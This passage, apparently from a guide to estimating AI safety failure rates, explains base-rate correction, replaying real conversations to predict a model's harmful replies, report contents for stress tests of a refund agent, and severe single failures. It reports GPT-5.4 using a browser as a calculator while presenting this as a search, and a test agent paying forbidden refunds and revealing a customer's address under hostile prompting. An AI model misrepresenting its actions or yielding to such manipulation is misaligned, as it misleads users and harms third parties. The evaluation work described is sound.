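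The shares of real messages are uncertain as well. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same applies to a shop that uses a classifier to count hostile customers. Suppose 0.2% are hostile, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 0.5% of everyone else. It will flag 0.68% of customers, more than three times the true share. If the shop has measured the classifier's errors on conversations that people have labelled, it can correct the figure:

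true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With these numbers, (0.68% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) gives back the true share of 0.2%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If that rate were actually 0.6%, the true share would be only about 0.09%.

### Tests built from real traffic

A developer with recent records can avoid weighting by testing on a random sample of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed such use of their data. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they made the same measurement on real traffic.

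They also tried to estimate rates in real use from rates on difficult prompts. For each category of harmful content, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the two rates for three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate in real use. The last three columns of the table give rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Failures of GPT-5.4 on difficult prompts | Estimate converted from difficult prompts | Estimate from replayed conversations | Rate in real use |
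|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

No single factor converts the first column into the last. The failure rate on difficult prompts is about 330 times the rate in real use for harassment, 1,200 times for violence and 60 times for sexual content. The model never failed on the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but it failed 11.4 times per 100,000 replies in real use.

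Converting from past models worked fairly well for harassment and violence, but badly where the model no longer failed on the difficult prompts. Replaying conversations gave the better estimate in six of the nine categories where both were available. It was also better at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common, getting the direction right for 12 of the 13 rates that changed by at least half, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, in which neither model produced any extremist content.

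However, across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replaying conversations did no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it. Replay was more useful where behaviour had changed substantially. In its worst error, GPT-5.4 used the web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 21 times as often as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service, not to changes in what users wrote.

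Replaying conversations works better for chatbots than for customer service agents. The new model writes only one reply, so the test can't show how a customer would react to it or whether the agent would finish the task. Early trials with several turns did not improve the chatbot estimates. To estimate a success rate for whole conversations, a shop still needs simulated users or people.

The method also can't find very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends using the method alongside adversarial tests. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra still includes results on challenging requests from real use and from people who tried to make the model misbehave. For the rarest risks, Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations that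 are more likely to go wrong and then correcting for that choice, which would again be importance weighting.

People without access to private records can make estimates from WildChat conversations. These estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data.

### What a test report should state

The report on a stress test should let readers do the weighting themselves. For the shop's test, it might contain the following:

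| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether lies and threats make the agent pay refunds that the policy forbids |
| Definition of failure | The agent pays a forbidden refund, whether or not the customer asked for it |
| How the shop chose the users | 400 hostile customers, written with the complaints team, and 600 customers based on a random sample of last year's conversations |
| Known differences from real users | Hostile customers write longer messages than real ones, and nobody sends photos |
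| Raw failure rates | 100 of 400 hostile customers (25%) and 6 of 600 others (1%) |
| Weighted estimates | 50 to 2,500 failures with hostile customers per million conversations, if they are 0.02% to 1% of real customers, and an overall rate of 1.0% to 1.2% before allowing for chance |
| Severity | £40 per forbidden refund. In one further conversation, the agent revealed another customer's address |

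The raw rates for each group are especially useful because another shop can put its own estimate of the share of customers who are hostile, say 3%, into the formula. It couldn't do this with only the combined rate of 10.6%.

The definition of failure can change which assistant looks safer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts failure rates into expected incidents by multiplying them by the number of queries. In its tests, 6.10% of replies from the model GPT-OSS were gibberish. The model Gemma wrote almost no gibberish but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore makes Gemma look safer relative to GPT-OSS.

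### When one failure is enough

Weighting only counts failures, which is reasonable for £40 refunds. But it also counts a revealed address as 0.005 of a failure if a hostile customer obtained it. If that customer was looking for a former partner in hiding, the small weight would conceal the most important result of the test. The report should therefore list severe failures separately as well as including them in an average.

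A single failure is enough to justify a repair or a delayed release if it could cause death or other irreversible harm and a real person could trigger it with realistic effort. Giving a suicidal user instructions for self-harm meets this standard even if nobody knows how often it would happen. A harmful reply that appears only after millions of attempts may not meet it, unless someone has a reason and the means to make that many attempts.

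Even a rare failure can happen many times on a service with many users. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A test of a million realistic conversations has about a 10% chance of finding it, but a service with a billion conversations a year would have about 100 such failures. If a stress test finds such a failure, the developer should publish how the user caused it, how many attempts it took and what has changed since, even if the developer can't estimate the rate.
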